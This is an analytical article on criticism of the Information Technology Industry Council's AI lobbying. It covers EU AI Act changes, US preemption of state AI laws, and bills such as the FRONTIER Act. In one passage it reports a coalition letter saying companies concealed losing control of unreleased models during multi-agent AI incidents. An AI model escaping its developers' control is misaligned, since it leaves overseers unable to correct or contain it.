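# Criticism of the Information Technology Industry Council's AI lobbying

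## What ITI is and what it asks of governments on AI

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a Washington trade association that lobbies governments for about 80 technology companies, including chipmakers, cloud providers and developers of AI models. It works in the United States and the European Union. Its two main requests on AI are for laws that place duties on risky uses and leave most other uses alone, and for one US national standard that overrides state AI laws. Watchdog groups and AI safety organizations argue that this kind of lobbying weakens binding safety rules. ITI answers that its lobbying makes rules workable. Most of the critics criticize "Big Tech" or its trade groups, and only a few name ITI. ITI is separate from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which is a think tank.

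### Members, money and consensus

ITI dates from 1916. Its senior vice president, Mike Flynn, told the Senate banking committee that ITI's members operate "at every layer of the AI technology stack", from chips and data centers to consumer applications (*AI and the American Dream*, Flynn 2026). He named OpenAI, Google, Intel and Microsoft as members. ITI therefore represents both companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models, and companies that sell chips or build products on other firms' models. Shifting a legal duty from a model's maker to its user would move costs from some ITI members to others.

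ITI (2025) described itself as "a consensus-driven organization" in a footnote to a September letter to congressional leaders, and said the letter was "not the position of any one company". Part of its AI work happens in the AI Futures Initiative, a group of technical and policy experts from member companies. Courtney Lang, the ITI vice president who directed the group, described it to a House subcommittee in *Leveraging AI to Enhance American Communications* (2023). An outsider reading an ITI document cannot tell which members pushed for a sentence and which accepted it reluctantly. For critics, ITI's positions are therefore fair evidence of what its membership will sign, but poor evidence of what Microsoft or OpenAI wants in particular.

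ITI's AI agenda also extends beyond rules on models. In the September letter, ITI opposed or asked Congress to rework bills on chip exports, chip tracking and remote access to American cloud computing, arguing that they would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers. It backed an additional $122 million for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces existing export controls.

ITI's members pay dues. Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* lists a $250,000 payment to ITI, the consulting firm's second-largest on the list, of which $43,750 (17.5%) counted as lobbying. That share is a limited guide to ITI's influence because American law defines lobbying narrowly. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, for example, excludes testimony to congressional committees and responses to published requests for comment, and ITI has made many of its most detailed AI proposals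 in those two forms.

ITI discloses the lobbying that the Act covers in quarterly filings. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists nine lobbyists and fourteen issue areas, including taxes, immigration, energy and trade. It names the chip export bills one by one. The entry on AI regulation is much less specific. It reads "Issues related to artificial intelligence", next to a list of the bodies that ITI contacted, including both houses of Congress, the White House and the Federal Trade Commission. The report lists no stand-alone bill on AI safety or on state AI laws. Filers have to state the topics they lobbied on, but not which side they took. ITI also uses outside lobbyists, and Fierce Government Relations has registered to work for it.

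The larger figures cited in this debate cover other spenders. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026) counts $41.8 million in US federal lobbying by 11 companies and their leading trade associations between January and June 2026. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), which tallies companies' and associations' own entries in the EU lobby register, finds that the 23 biggest tech spenders together declare €73 million a year for lobbying in Brussels. Microsoft alone declares €7 million, 40% more than in 2020, and this budget is separate from ITI's.

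### Three distinctions behind the dispute

Risk-based regulation imposes more duties on AI uses or systems that could do more harm, so most systems carry few duties. Under the approach that ITI's president, Jason Oxman, described in a written statement for a Senate forum (Oxman, 2023, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*), an AI system that serves as a safety component in the water supply would count as high-risk, but a chatbot that answers a water utility's billing questions would not. Almost nobody in the debate rejects this idea outright, but people disagree about who should decide what counts as high-risk and whether to classify uses or models.

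A voluntary standard is a safety practice that companies adopt by choice and can drop without legal penalty. ITI's favorite example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. Another federal agency, NTIA, describes the framework as "a voluntary process". A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority or a court can enforce, such as the Food and Drug Administration's requirement that makers show the AI medical devices it reviews are safe and effective before release.

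In comments to NIST on AI standards, ITI asked governments to limit mandatory requirements in favor of "voluntary implementation and self-attestation". Self-attestation means a company vouches for its own compliance, with no outside inspector. ITI argued that AI was changing fast and that a standard fixed too early could hold the technology back. If governments imposed requirements later, ITI wanted them to follow international practice for checking compliance.

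Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Suppose Congress requires AI developers to publish a safety plan, and a state also requires an outside audit. The audit requirement stands if the federal law is a floor, which states may exceed, but not if it is a ceiling. The same federal duty can therefore raise or lower the total protection in a given state, depending on the kind of preemption and the state's existing law.

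### What ITI has asked for since 2017

ITI released its AI Policy Principles on October 24, 2017, when its members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft, according to Inside Privacy's *Information Technology Industry Council Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles Calling for Industry Responsibility*. The Principles proposed no new legal duties for companies. ITI encouraged governments to look first at their existing policy tools, under the heading "Flexible Regulatory Approach", which 9to5Mac reproduced. It urged governments to be cautious before adopting new laws, regulations or taxes, and discouraged them from demanding access to source code, algorithms or encryption keys, as MacRumors reported.

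The Principles also gave companies responsibilities, at least on paper. ITI wrote that industry had a responsibility to build principles into AI design "beyond compliance with existing laws". It wanted humans to be able to control AI systems and developers to use large datasets to avoid harmful bias. Explaining why ITI published the Principles, its then president, Dean Garfield, told the news site Axios that the group had learned "painful lessons" from sitting out earlier debates about new technology, and that the industry's ability to innovate would depend on how society saw it. Gizmodo quickly responded with an article that named ITI and asked whether telling governments to think twice about AI laws was a good idea, given mounting concerns about safety, ethics and social justice.

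By 2023 ITI was telling Congress when it would accept a new law. In September of that year, Rob Strayer, ITI's head of policy, told a Senate subcommittee that legislation makes sense only where a specific harm exists and current law is insufficient or absent (Strayer, 2023, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*). Strayer then listed a good deal of current law that might apply, covering copyright, consumer protection, product liability, civil rights and medical privacy. This test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the new rule.

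Strayer did accept that people should know when an AI system plays a significant role in a decision or deals with them directly, and that they should get a plain account of what it can do and where it falls short. The deployer, the organization that uses the system, would make these disclosures, rather than the developer that built it. Companies would tailor the details to the context, and no law should force them to reveal source code. Strayer also found one "undeniable regulatory gap", the lack of a federal privacy law, and supported a federal law that would preempt state privacy laws. But ITI had objected to mandatory evaluations of algorithm design and impact assessments in an earlier privacy bill, calling them premature and so broad that they might cover every algorithm.

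Strayer argued that heavy regulation would drive research abroad, perhaps to authoritarian rivals, and that the falling price of computing would make it easier to leave. The evidence was weak. Strayer said the price was falling 70% a year without giving a source, and cited a survey on how much executives valued AI from Accenture, a dues-paying ITI member. Neither shows that any AI developer had moved, or would move, because of a safety rule.

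Oxman's November 1, 2023 statement for the Senate forum gives the fullest account of what ITI would let a law cover. Oxman offered a baseline definition in which a use is high-risk if a system's decision could cause harm or materially affect a person's access to goods and services, along with other matters that pose a significant risk to fundamental rights. Oxman warned against labeling whole sectors or classes of technology as high-risk, since such labels would catch many harmless uses. For critical infrastructure, the definition would cover only safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. This wording closely follows the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Oxman also advised Congress to use the term "risk" instead of "impact" so that American law would match foreign legislation.

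Oxman also divided responsibility for AI risks between developers and deployers. Developers choose the training data and test the model, so they should handle risks in the model itself and document its limits. Deployers, such as a hospital or a bank, decide what the model is for and should assess the risks of that use. The argument has some force, because the developer of a general model often cannot know how it will be used. It works less well for dangers that are present however the model is used, such as an ability to help with cyberattacks, which Oxman's own division would make the developer's responsibility. Yet Oxman concluded that government should confine itself to "critical risks in specific use cases", which leaves unclear what law, if any, would hold developers to their duties.

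Two weeks later Lang took up that question in the House testimony. President Biden had just ordered developers to report information to the government about models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Lang doubted that computing power necessarily indicates risk, and asked who in the Commerce Department would collect the information, for what purpose, and how they would protect it. The objection matters because laws on frontier models often use training computation to decide which models they cover. A regulator who drops that measure needs another way to identify dangerous models before anyone uses them.

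ITI's 2024 AI Accountability Framework went further towards duties on models, but only as practices. The 11-page document lists seven baseline practices, as Burgan reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk. Under the framework, companies should assess risks early and throughout development, test frontier models for vulnerabilities before release, and share information with other firms along the supply chain. They should also tell users when they are dealing with AI, use sound training data, build in security, and appoint AI risk officers. ITI assigned responsibilities to developers, deployers and "integrators", which are firms that build AI into products for others to use. ITI had also described the integrator's role in comments to NIST on generative AI.

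The Framework also introduced "auditability", which an organization meets by keeping documentation of its risk assessments. Without such records, an outside auditor or accident investigator would have little to work with, but the definition does not call for an auditor. The Framework would not make any of the seven practices compulsory. Lang presented it as a description of what companies already did and a guide that policymakers could build on, and gave consumer trust as the reason, since trust helps people adopt AI. ANSI's *ITI and NIST Virtual Event* (2024) lists a joint event on the subject for July 25, 2024, with a policy director from NIST's AI Safety Institute among the speakers.

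State law became central to ITI's requests in October 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the public which regulations to reform to promote AI innovation and adoption, with responses due October 27 (OSTP 2025). ITI replied that more than 1,000 state bills that year alone had produced "regulatory fragmentation" and rising compliance costs, as Kristen Smith reported in *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation* (2025). ITI urged the administration to work with Congress on a unified, risk-based federal standard that preempts state regulations. In 2023 Strayer had asked for preemption only on privacy, and Oxman had not asked for it at all.

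The proposal would make whatever Congress wrote into that standard compulsory. In Smith's account, ITI was much more definite about preemption than about the duties. It did not explicitly choose between a floor and a ceiling, but its complaint suggests a ceiling, because under a floor states could keep passing stricter laws and the fragmentation would remain.

ITI's submission also asked agencies to revisit older rules. Two years earlier, Oxman had given the Senate two examples of existing regulation that could already deal with AI, the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices and the banking regulators' guidance on model risk. In 2025, Smith reported, ITI counted medical device approval among the policies that had fallen behind AI, and described model risk guidance, apparently the same guidance, as outdated. It also listed the voluntary commitments that AI companies had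 made under President Biden. Updating a rule is different from repealing it, and AI had changed a great deal in two years. But ITI's criticism of its own examples is hard to reconcile with its case against new laws, which depends on the old ones being good enough.

Critics bring three charges against this program, whether they attribute it to ITI, its members or the whole industry. They say that risk-based wording narrows the rules until many dangerous systems fall outside them, that voluntary standards replace binding ones, and that preemption removes state laws that protect people now in exchange for a federal standard that may be weaker or never arrive.

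## The European charge: ITI and the weakening of the AI Act

Critics' most detailed case about AI lobbying concerns the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices. Companies may sell high-risk systems, but the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Some other systems carry only transparency duties, such as labeling AI-generated images, and most carry very few duties. General-purpose AI models, which developers can build into many products, have their own obligations.

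A system can count as high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because it is used in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring, education, policing or migration. In the sensitive areas, Article 6(3) lets a provider avoid the high-risk classification if it concludes that its own system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system does only a narrow or preparatory task. A program that converts job applications into a common format might qualify, while one that ranks the applicants would not. The provider has to document its reasoning and enter the system in a public EU database, but no outside body has to approve the decision beforehand.

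### The case from 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such exemption and treated every system in a listed area as high-risk. In its November 2023 report *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates corporate lobbying in Brussels, traced how the exemption was added. It found that Uber, Snap and Spotify had complained to the Commission about the high-risk categories, and that many companies wanted to judge the risk of their products themselves. The European Parliament then added an opt-out for providers that notified the authorities. In the closed negotiations that followed, the Commission proposed conditions that providers would apply to themselves. Parliament's legal service objected that this "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously", and more than a hundred civil society organizations also objected. The negotiators accepted the proposal in principle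 in late October.

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained much of its evidence through freedom-of-information requests. Commission minutes show that Microsoft asked in March 2023 for rules focused on applications rather than the technology, much as ITI did in Washington. Papers from the Swedish government include a Microsoft position dated October 13 that favored rules for only the most capable models. Four days later, the press first reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models, so Microsoft probably had inside information.

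The group also counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament had registered in 2023 by mid-October. Two-thirds of them (185) were with companies or trade associations, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

Companies had far more access than their critics by these counts, but the counts do not measure what that access changed. There were also other pressures for lighter rules. France, for example, wanted them for general-purpose models partly because it hoped to build its own AI industry around the start-up Mistral AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that Big Tech had "largely succeeded" in preventing requirements for such models was premature, because the final Act imposed obligations on them. These obligations already applied when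 the European Commission proposed amending the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025).

*Byte by byte* does not name ITI. It mostly criticizes Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are ITI members today, and the trade association it discusses most is the American Chamber of Commerce. An earlier report, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (February 2023), argued that US tech companies had reduced safety obligations and that EU institutions had narrowed the Act's definition of AI. Its published summary does not name ITI either.

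*Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research center that studies multinational companies, reports that 37 of the 56 experts in the AI group the Commission set up in 2018 represented the tech industry. It argues that their influence led the Commission to treat AI as a matter of product safety and to leave key details to private standards bodies. According to SOMO, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU tech rules. The article also criticizes several think tanks, including ITIF, whose name is similar to ITI's.

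### ITI's request on sensitive data

In November 2025, the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a set of proposals to amend EU digital laws, including the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl responded in January 2026 with *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*, which names ITI and compares passages from the proposals with passages from lobby papers. It also puts the digital industry's annual lobby spending at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. Those totals cover the whole industry and don't show ITI's share.

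The two groups quote ITI once. ITI wanted an allowance in Article 10(5) of the AI Act "extended to the training of all AI systems and GPAI [general-purpose AI] models". The quotation links to the Commission's autumn 2025 call for evidence, which drew 513 responses.

Article 10(5) dealt with a conflict between privacy and fairness. The GDPR generally forbids companies from processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, health or sexuality. But a bank that wants to check whether its credit model rejects more applicants from one ethnic group needs to know who belongs to that group. As the EU AI Act's *Recital 70* explains, the Act therefore let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

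The provider had to meet six conditions. It could use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. It had to limit re-use and protect the data, control and document access, and keep the data from other parties. It also had to delete the data after correcting the bias, or sooner if the retention period ran out, and record why it had needed the data. The AI Act gave no such permission to companies with lower-risk systems or developers of general-purpose models. ITI and Google both asked the Commission to extend it to them.

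Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl are right that the Commission extended the permission to process sensitive data beyond high-risk systems, but the passage they quote does not show it. They quote the opening of the proposed Article 4a, which covers only high-risk systems, as Article 10(5) did. The extension is in the second paragraph, which lets providers and deployers of other AI systems and models process the data where "necessary and proportionate". The quotation also stops before the six conditions, which the Commission kept for high-risk providers. Someone who read only the quotation and its heading, "Using your sensitive data to train AI", could easily think that the Commission had given developers a general license to train on sensitive data. The Omnibus also proposed a broader change to the GDPR on AI training, but on that proposal the two groups quote other trade associations,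 namely CCIA, DigitalEurope and Dot Europe.

The Commission also lowered the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", a change ITI did not request in the quoted sentence. Lawmakers restored the stricter test, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers all AI systems and models, as ITI had asked, but requires strict necessity and all six conditions throughout. The newly covered companies may use the data only to counter biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

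The argument for the change is that AI systems outside the high-risk category can also be biased. The European Parliament and Council give the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits and licenses, which can shut some groups out of public services. The trade association CCIA Europe (2026) also welcomed the wider legal basis, and ITI had been telling developers to guard against biased data since its 2017 Principles. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, sets out three objections: merely storing sensitive data creates risks for the people concerned, companies could abuse an exception, and having the data does not guarantee a fair system. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl emphasize the last point, citing research that statistical corrections often fail and miss many forms of discrimination.

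If enforced, the six conditions partly address the worry about storage and abuse. The doubt about effectiveness is harder to address. But Article 4a doesn't remove any safety requirement for AI systems. Any harm it causes would be to privacy, so ITI's request is weak evidence that ITI weakens binding safety rules.

### What matching texts can prove

A match between a lobby paper and a proposal shows only that the lobbyist and the Commission agree. The lobbyist may have persuaded the Commission, both may have seen the same problem, or a third party may have persuaded the Commission first. Google's request was nearly identical to ITI's, so even if lobbying did produce Article 4a, the match would not show whose lobbying was responsible. The call for evidence closed on October 14 and the Commission published its proposal on November 19, which left little time for a new idea to enter a legislative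 text, but companies may have raised it earlier in one of the many private meetings the Commission held that year.

The method also selects for successful lobbying, because Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl looked for positions that the Commission had adopted and don't say how many requests it rejected. Their evidence therefore can't show how often lobbyists got their way. To their credit, the two groups sometimes weigh rival explanations, and they conclude that insurers' lobbying mattered more than Big Tech's on automated decision-making. Still, the internal documents from 2023 are better evidence because they show who approached whom, when, and with what knowledge.

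The Commission published a working paper on the changes but no full impact assessment, arguing that they were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. This made its reasons harder to check, because a full assessment would have had to set out the alternatives and explain why the Commission rejected them. Ireland's human rights commission (IHREC) objected in its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* that the proposal was going ahead without adequate assessment or public consultation.

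The Business and Human Rights Centre, which collects companies' answers to allegations, invited ITI to respond to the January report. ITI did not, according to the Centre's *Information Technology Industry Council did not respond*. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond either, according to the Centre's *EU* page on the dispute. ITI's failure to respond is not an admission, but it means that its defense has to be pieced together from what it signed elsewhere.

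### The delay and the public database

The January report does not quote ITI in its other two AI Act examples, which concern a delay to the high-risk rules and an exemption from the public database.

Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them until it had confirmed that technical standards or other guidance were available, but no later than December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote CCIA and DigitalEurope asking for at least 12 months between the standards and the duties, and Meta asking for a pause. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU had made the 12-month request in July 2025, in its *Digital Omnibus*. The final law keeps the Commission's two deadlines as the starting dates, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a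 summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. When negotiators reached the deal in May, Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that critics saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech".

On April 10, 2026, ITI signed the software group BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) with 14 other associations, including BSA, CCIA Europe and Dot Europe. Parliament and the member states had both accepted fixed deadlines by then, and the signers welcomed those deadlines. ITI therefore supported the delay, but the statement is not evidence that it campaigned for one in 2025.

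The signers mainly argued for simplification, but they also appealed to legal certainty, and on the high-risk rules they had a point. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and harmonized standards are supposed to set out how companies test for that. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that those standards were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reply that a delay leaves risky systems on the market without safeguards and gives lobbyists more time to weaken the Act.

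*Byte by byte* quotes an anonymous participant who called the standard-setting process "so captured" by large companies. If that is accurate, the industry was citing the lateness of work it largely controlled, although Corporate Europe Observatory offers no evidence that companies slowed the work. Late standards justify some delay, but fixed dates are a cruder remedy than the Commission's trigger because the duties now wait until December 2027 even if the standards are ready earlier.

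In the April statement, the signers also asked that providers of existing generative AI systems get 12 months instead of six before they had to mark their output. They backed an amendment to move a group of product laws, including those on medical devices, into a section of the Act where most of its high-risk rules do not apply directly and the requirements have to come from sector law. Lawmakers made this change only for machinery, according to Lewis Silkin, though they also told the Commission to limit duties that other product laws already cover equally well. The signers supported one new binding rule, a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

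The critics' charge against ITI is strongest on the database. The Commission wanted to stop requiring registration from providers that had used the Article 6(3) exemption. These providers would still have had to document their assessment and give it to national authorities on request. Microsoft had argued for almost the same arrangement in 2023, according to *Byte by byte*. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl write that the change would remove "any possibility of public oversight". That is an overstatement, because authorities could still request the assessment. But an authority is unlikely to ask about a system it has never heard of, and journalists and researchers would have had no right to request the assessment.

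The January report attributes this request to DigitalEurope and Dot Europe. Three months later, ITI and the other signers recommended "returning to the Commission's proposal", saying that this would reduce disproportionate burdens on companies and enforcement authorities. The burden on companies seems small, because a provider that has already written its assessment only has to enter the system in a database. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* records that Parliament and the member states both rejected the exemption. They left out the Commission's rewrite of Article 6(4), the paragraph that ties the exit to registration.

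## The American charge: voluntary standards and the override of state laws

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. The dispute is mainly about whether Congress should override such state laws and what it should replace them with. ITI wants Congress to override them, so its critics need to know which federal duties it would accept in return.

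### From the moratorium to the executive order

Supporters of preemption first tried to get it without offering federal rules in exchange. In 2025 they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium would have spared generally applicable laws, such as fraud statutes, but replaced other state AI laws with "essentially nothing", as Bullock (2026) put it in *Congress Should Do Something*.

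As Smith described it, ITI's October 2025 request to the White House paired preemption with a federal standard, so it was less drastic than the moratorium, at least in theory. In December 2025 Oxman called for a "preemptive national framework". On December 11 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

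An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, so the industry still needed Congress to act. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order is weak evidence of ITI's influence, because the trade association CCIA was also arguing for preemption and the White House had its own reasons to want it.

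### What the June draft would have barred

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Sponsors circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. Oxman presented the act as a way to "win the AI race", according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected that the federal structure "does not justify preempting states' ability to pass their own AI safeguards".

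For three years, the congressional discussion draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", with exemptions for generally applicable laws and "post-deployment activities". A state could still have regulated how a landlord uses AI to screen tenants. Some descriptions made the bar sound total. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would "freeze state laws on the topic for three years".

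The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* made the opposite mistake, reporting that the draft would not override state frontier laws such as Illinois's. The preemption section of the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is titled "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development", and those laws regulate model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could preempt all three frontier laws.

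Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI risk, thought that the clause would reach well beyond those three. The draft defined "development" to include choosing training objectives, fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it is safe to release. On that definition, Bullock expected courts to bar several other measures:

- Texas's TRAIGA, which among other things forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material
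- California's AB 2013, which covers disclosure of training data
- Colorado's SB 189, which replaced the state's earlier law on algorithmic bias
- some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions

The status of state laws on children's chatbots was less clear. If a state forbade chatbots from encouraging self-harm, the law would apply to whoever operates the chatbot, but the operator might be able to comply only by having the model retrained. Bullock expected judges to look at a law's practical effect, and cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*. In that case the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let the state do.

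In exchange, developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to report critical incidents and publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Independent organizations would have audited the developers under licenses from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. CAISI would have received $100 million a year and the power to penalize a developer that failed to hire an auditor or open its records.

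Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". That was accurate for laws on model development. Haworth also said the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return", overlooking the audits and the exemption for general laws. The complaint is fairer on child safety, because the draft threatened some state protections for children and offered no federal ones in exchange.

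### The case for repairing the draft

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought Congress should not pass it as written. The argument for it starts from the weakness of the state laws. xAI complied with California's law by publishing a framework that described its safety practices only in general terms, and the state had no realistic way to demand more. Illinois requires audits, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, which rewards auditors who cause the least trouble. A federal agency with power to write detailed rules could set a minimum quality for the frameworks and revoke the licenses of lax auditors.

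Bullock also argued that without legislation, the government would improvise. On June 12 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. No law had been designed for such a case, and Anthropic had no settled procedure for contesting the decision.

Bullock weighed this against the state laws that legislatures would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks grew. States had found it much easier than Congress to legislate on AI, so a broad bar on state laws could leave the country with rules designed for the models of 2026. The draft also had an enforcement gap. A developer could hire an auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the auditor's advice, possibly without penalty.

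Bullock's remedy was "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress would override state rules on catastrophic risk only where it created federal rules for the same purpose. Bullock predicted that most AI safety groups that opposed the draft would then support it or become neutral. This case depends heavily on the Commerce Department using its powers well, and Bullock admitted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had shown little sign of taking AI safety concerns seriously.

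### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan moved a long way towards one-to-one preemption in the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it in July with two more sponsors from each party, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. Section 9 of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers handle that risk, and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* identifies the target laws as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

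The Act would not bar all state AI rules. States would keep their general laws, rules for organizations that use AI, protections for minors and control over AI in state government. The Texas and Colorado laws on Bullock's list fall outside the three areas. But Section 9 has no end date, whereas the much broader bar in the June draft would have expired after three years.

The wording would also let a state argue that a duty already in force is not "new", although the sponsors plainly meant to reach existing laws. The part on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", but the federal duty to report falls only on developers of frontier models. A state might therefore lose the power to demand reports about a smaller model that no federal rule covers. A court could avoid that result by relying on the heading, which refers to "frontier AI".

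Larger developers would have more federal duties, and each group in the table would have its own duties plus those of the groups above it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit of compliance; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
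| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months | Retain a licensed outside organization to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

Breaking these rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. None of the three state laws gives a state comparable power over a model's development nationwide.

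These rules are binding, and some people who had disliked the June draft welcomed them. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, called the Act the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, and praised its narrower preemption.

The Act still has weak points. It treats risk as adequately mitigated when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass while remaining quite dangerous. None of its nine sections deals with whistleblowers. Officials could raise the computing threshold by regulation but could not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation. ITI's Courtney Lang questioned computing power as a measure of risk in 2023, and the same doubt supports the critics here.

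### The case for standards set by government

On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that would leave states free to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for federal AI safety rules, signed and published the letter (ARI, 2026). Other signers included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the consumer group Public Citizen. The letter criticizes AI companies in general and does not name ITI.

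The signers' best argument is that neither the public nor Congress can check whether a company is keeping its promises under a voluntary agreement, because the company decides how much to disclose. The signers wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The letter cites a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" over the summer without identifying them, which makes that part of its evidence hard to assess. ARI was somewhat more specific when it announced its own proposal, pointing to cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

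ARI wants the government to decide how safe a model has to be. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each framework would describe the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer". One company might promise to hold back a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, while another might do so only if the model could guide the whole project. Each would have to follow its own framework. The outside assessors would limit developers' freedom to set their own thresholds, but only for very large developers.

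ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) calls instead for binding federal standards for each developer's framework. ARI wants the standards based on the best industry practice and revised regularly, so companies would still influence the rules. ARI's president, Brad Carson, compared AI companies to automakers, banks and drug makers, which already follow federal rules. The comparison shows that binding rules can coexist with large and profitable industries. It helps less in deciding what an AI standard should require, because tests for dangerous capabilities are much newer than crash tests.

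ARI has been more flexible than the coalition on state laws. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepted that a strong federal framework could override state law within the functions Congress had taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act follows a similar principle but gives much of the checking to private organizations from the start. ARI wants the government to do that work first and hand it over only gradually, once a healthy market of approved private assessors exists.

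### ITI's replies

ITI mainly replies that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty different sets of rules. Its count of state bills overstates the problem, because most bills never become law. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Even 131 laws are a lot for a small company selling AI products nationwide, which may need a lawyer just to find out which rules apply.

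CCIA estimates that preemption would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate is not ITI's, and it is a poor measure of compliance costs. Broadband Breakfast explained that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA, based on its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption.

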